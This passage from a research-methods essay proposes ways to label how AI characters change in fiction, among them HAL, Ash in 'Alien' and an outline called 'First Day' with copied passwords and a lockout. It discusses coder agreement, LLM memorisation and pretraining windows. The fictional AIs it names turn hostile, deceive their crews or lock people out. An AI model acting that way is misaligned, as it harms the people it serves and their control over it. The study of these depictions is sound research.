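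Researchers may need fewer labelled examples, but they still need expert coders. Brei and colleagues used hand labels to choose their model and prompts. Llama-70B and GPT-4o-mini scored within a few points of each other on most traits, but they scored 75 and 39 respectively on whether a character's story reaches a clear resolution. Without the hand labels, a researcher could have picked the worse model and not noticed. Liu and colleagues recommend developing measures for individual features of narrative rather than a single benchmark of quality, which is another reason to check each field of the scheme separately.

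Many documents in large text collections are excerpts that lack the beginning of the story. If an excerpt starts with the AI already hostile, the coder should enter "not shown" for its initial state, even if they know the rest of the book. Anyone who counts the results must separate these cases from the AIs that didn't change. Otherwise, a collection full of final chapters would seem to be full of AIs that were always hostile.

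Plot summaries cause the opposite problem. They often state a motive that the work leaves open, as the fan page on Durandal does. Coders can copy that explanation, so they will probably agree more often about summaries than about the works themselves. A high κ would then show that the summary was clear, but not that coders could reach the same answer from the film or story.

A model may be able to code a famous character without using the document. Given a scene from the 1968 film, it could attribute HAL's behaviour to conflicting orders because its training data described the sequel. The results on novels hint at such background knowledge. Providing the arc improved scores least for *Harry Potter*, by 3.0 points, and most for *Anna Karenina*, by 5.6. The models' training data may have contained more about Harry, though five books are too few to be sure.

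Song and colleagues also tried two less popular novels, *He Knew He Was Right* and *The Odd Women*, and the arcs helped there too, so the improvement evidently doesn't depend on fame. But both novels are on Project Gutenberg, so they may well be in a model's training data. For their main comparison, Brei and colleagues took human-written stories only from the previous year, which is a better precaution if the model's training ended before those stories appeared.

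Long works are difficult even for a model that relies on the text. The chapter-by-chapter method passes a running summary from one chapter to the next, limited to 300 words in the state stream. If *First Day* had mentioned the copied passwords in passing in chapter one, the summary might have dropped them long before the lockout made them important. The coding model should therefore be able to search earlier chapters when it finds an apparent turn.

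Labels that cover a whole story may also be a poor guide to what a model learns from it. In the pretraining stage of Tice and colleagues' experiments, the model was trained on text in windows of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. A 90,000-word novel would fill about 60 windows, and the AI character's early and late states would almost never appear in the same one. A label such as "growth" would therefore usually describe a change that no single window shows. The model might still connect the windows through the character's name, but nobody has tested whether it does.

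Researchers who study training should therefore label each window of text as well as the whole work. A one-page summary of "The Bicentennial Man" may teach a model more about change than the story does, because the summary fits in a single window and follows Andrew from servant to citizen, while most windows from the story show him at only one stage of his life.

### A pilot study

A pilot could start with 120 complete short stories or scripts, each with an AI character. Someone who won't be coding should choose them so that the AI seems to change in about half. The selection should include AI antagonists and several stories that end in a reveal. The even split keeps chance agreement near 50 per cent, so if two coders agreed on 85 per cent of the stories, κ would be 0.70, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.83. Because the split is artificial, the pilot wouldn't show how often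 AIs change in fiction generally.

For 30 of the stories, the researchers would also prepare an excerpt from the last third and a plot summary. Coders who hadn't read the full stories would label these, because remembering the beginning could influence their labels. Comparing the labels would show how much information each format loses, and whether summaries produce agreement that the full text doesn't support.

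Two people would code all 120 complete stories independently after practising on other stories, and would note whether they already knew each one. The researchers should report the raw agreement, κ and the full table of counts for each field. Readers who saw only the 77 per cent raw agreement or only the κ of 0.04 would have been misled about the judgements on proposed arcs.

A third person would then examine each disagreement and correct the label if one coder missed a passage. If both coders applied the codebook reasonably but reached different answers, the researchers should rewrite the rule and test it on new stories. If the text supports both readings, the final label should be "cannot be determined". Forcing a choice, as in the study of dynamic and static protagonists, would make the labels look more certain than the text justifies. The researchers must calculate agreement from the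 original labels, since the final labels contain no disagreements.

Models would receive the same texts and codebook as the human coders, answer one field at a time and quote their evidence. A simple program can check whether each quotation occurs in the text. The fairest comparison is between a model's agreement with each human coder and the two coders' agreement with each other. Scoring against the final labels would favor the human coders, because their votes influence those labels.

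The last part tests whether a model is reading or remembering. It uses a few famous works in three versions, as in this example for *Alien*:

| Version | What the researchers change | Correct label for Ash's main goal | Sign that the model is relying on memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | No change | None from this version alone |
| Renamed | The names, the ship and the look of the creature | No change | It labels the original correctly but not this version |
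| Altered | Ash sincerely tries to keep the creature out until the company reprograms him by radio | Changed by outside tampering | It still says that he had the goal all along |

The altered version is the most informative, because a model might recognise the plot of *Alien* even with the names changed. After the model labels a renamed story, the researchers can ask it to identify the source, then analyse separately the stories it recognised. They should also include new stories written for the pilot. *First Day*, *The Rewrite* and *Standing Orders* could serve as outlines, but their causes of change are much clearer than those in most published fiction, so a writer would have to make them less obvious.
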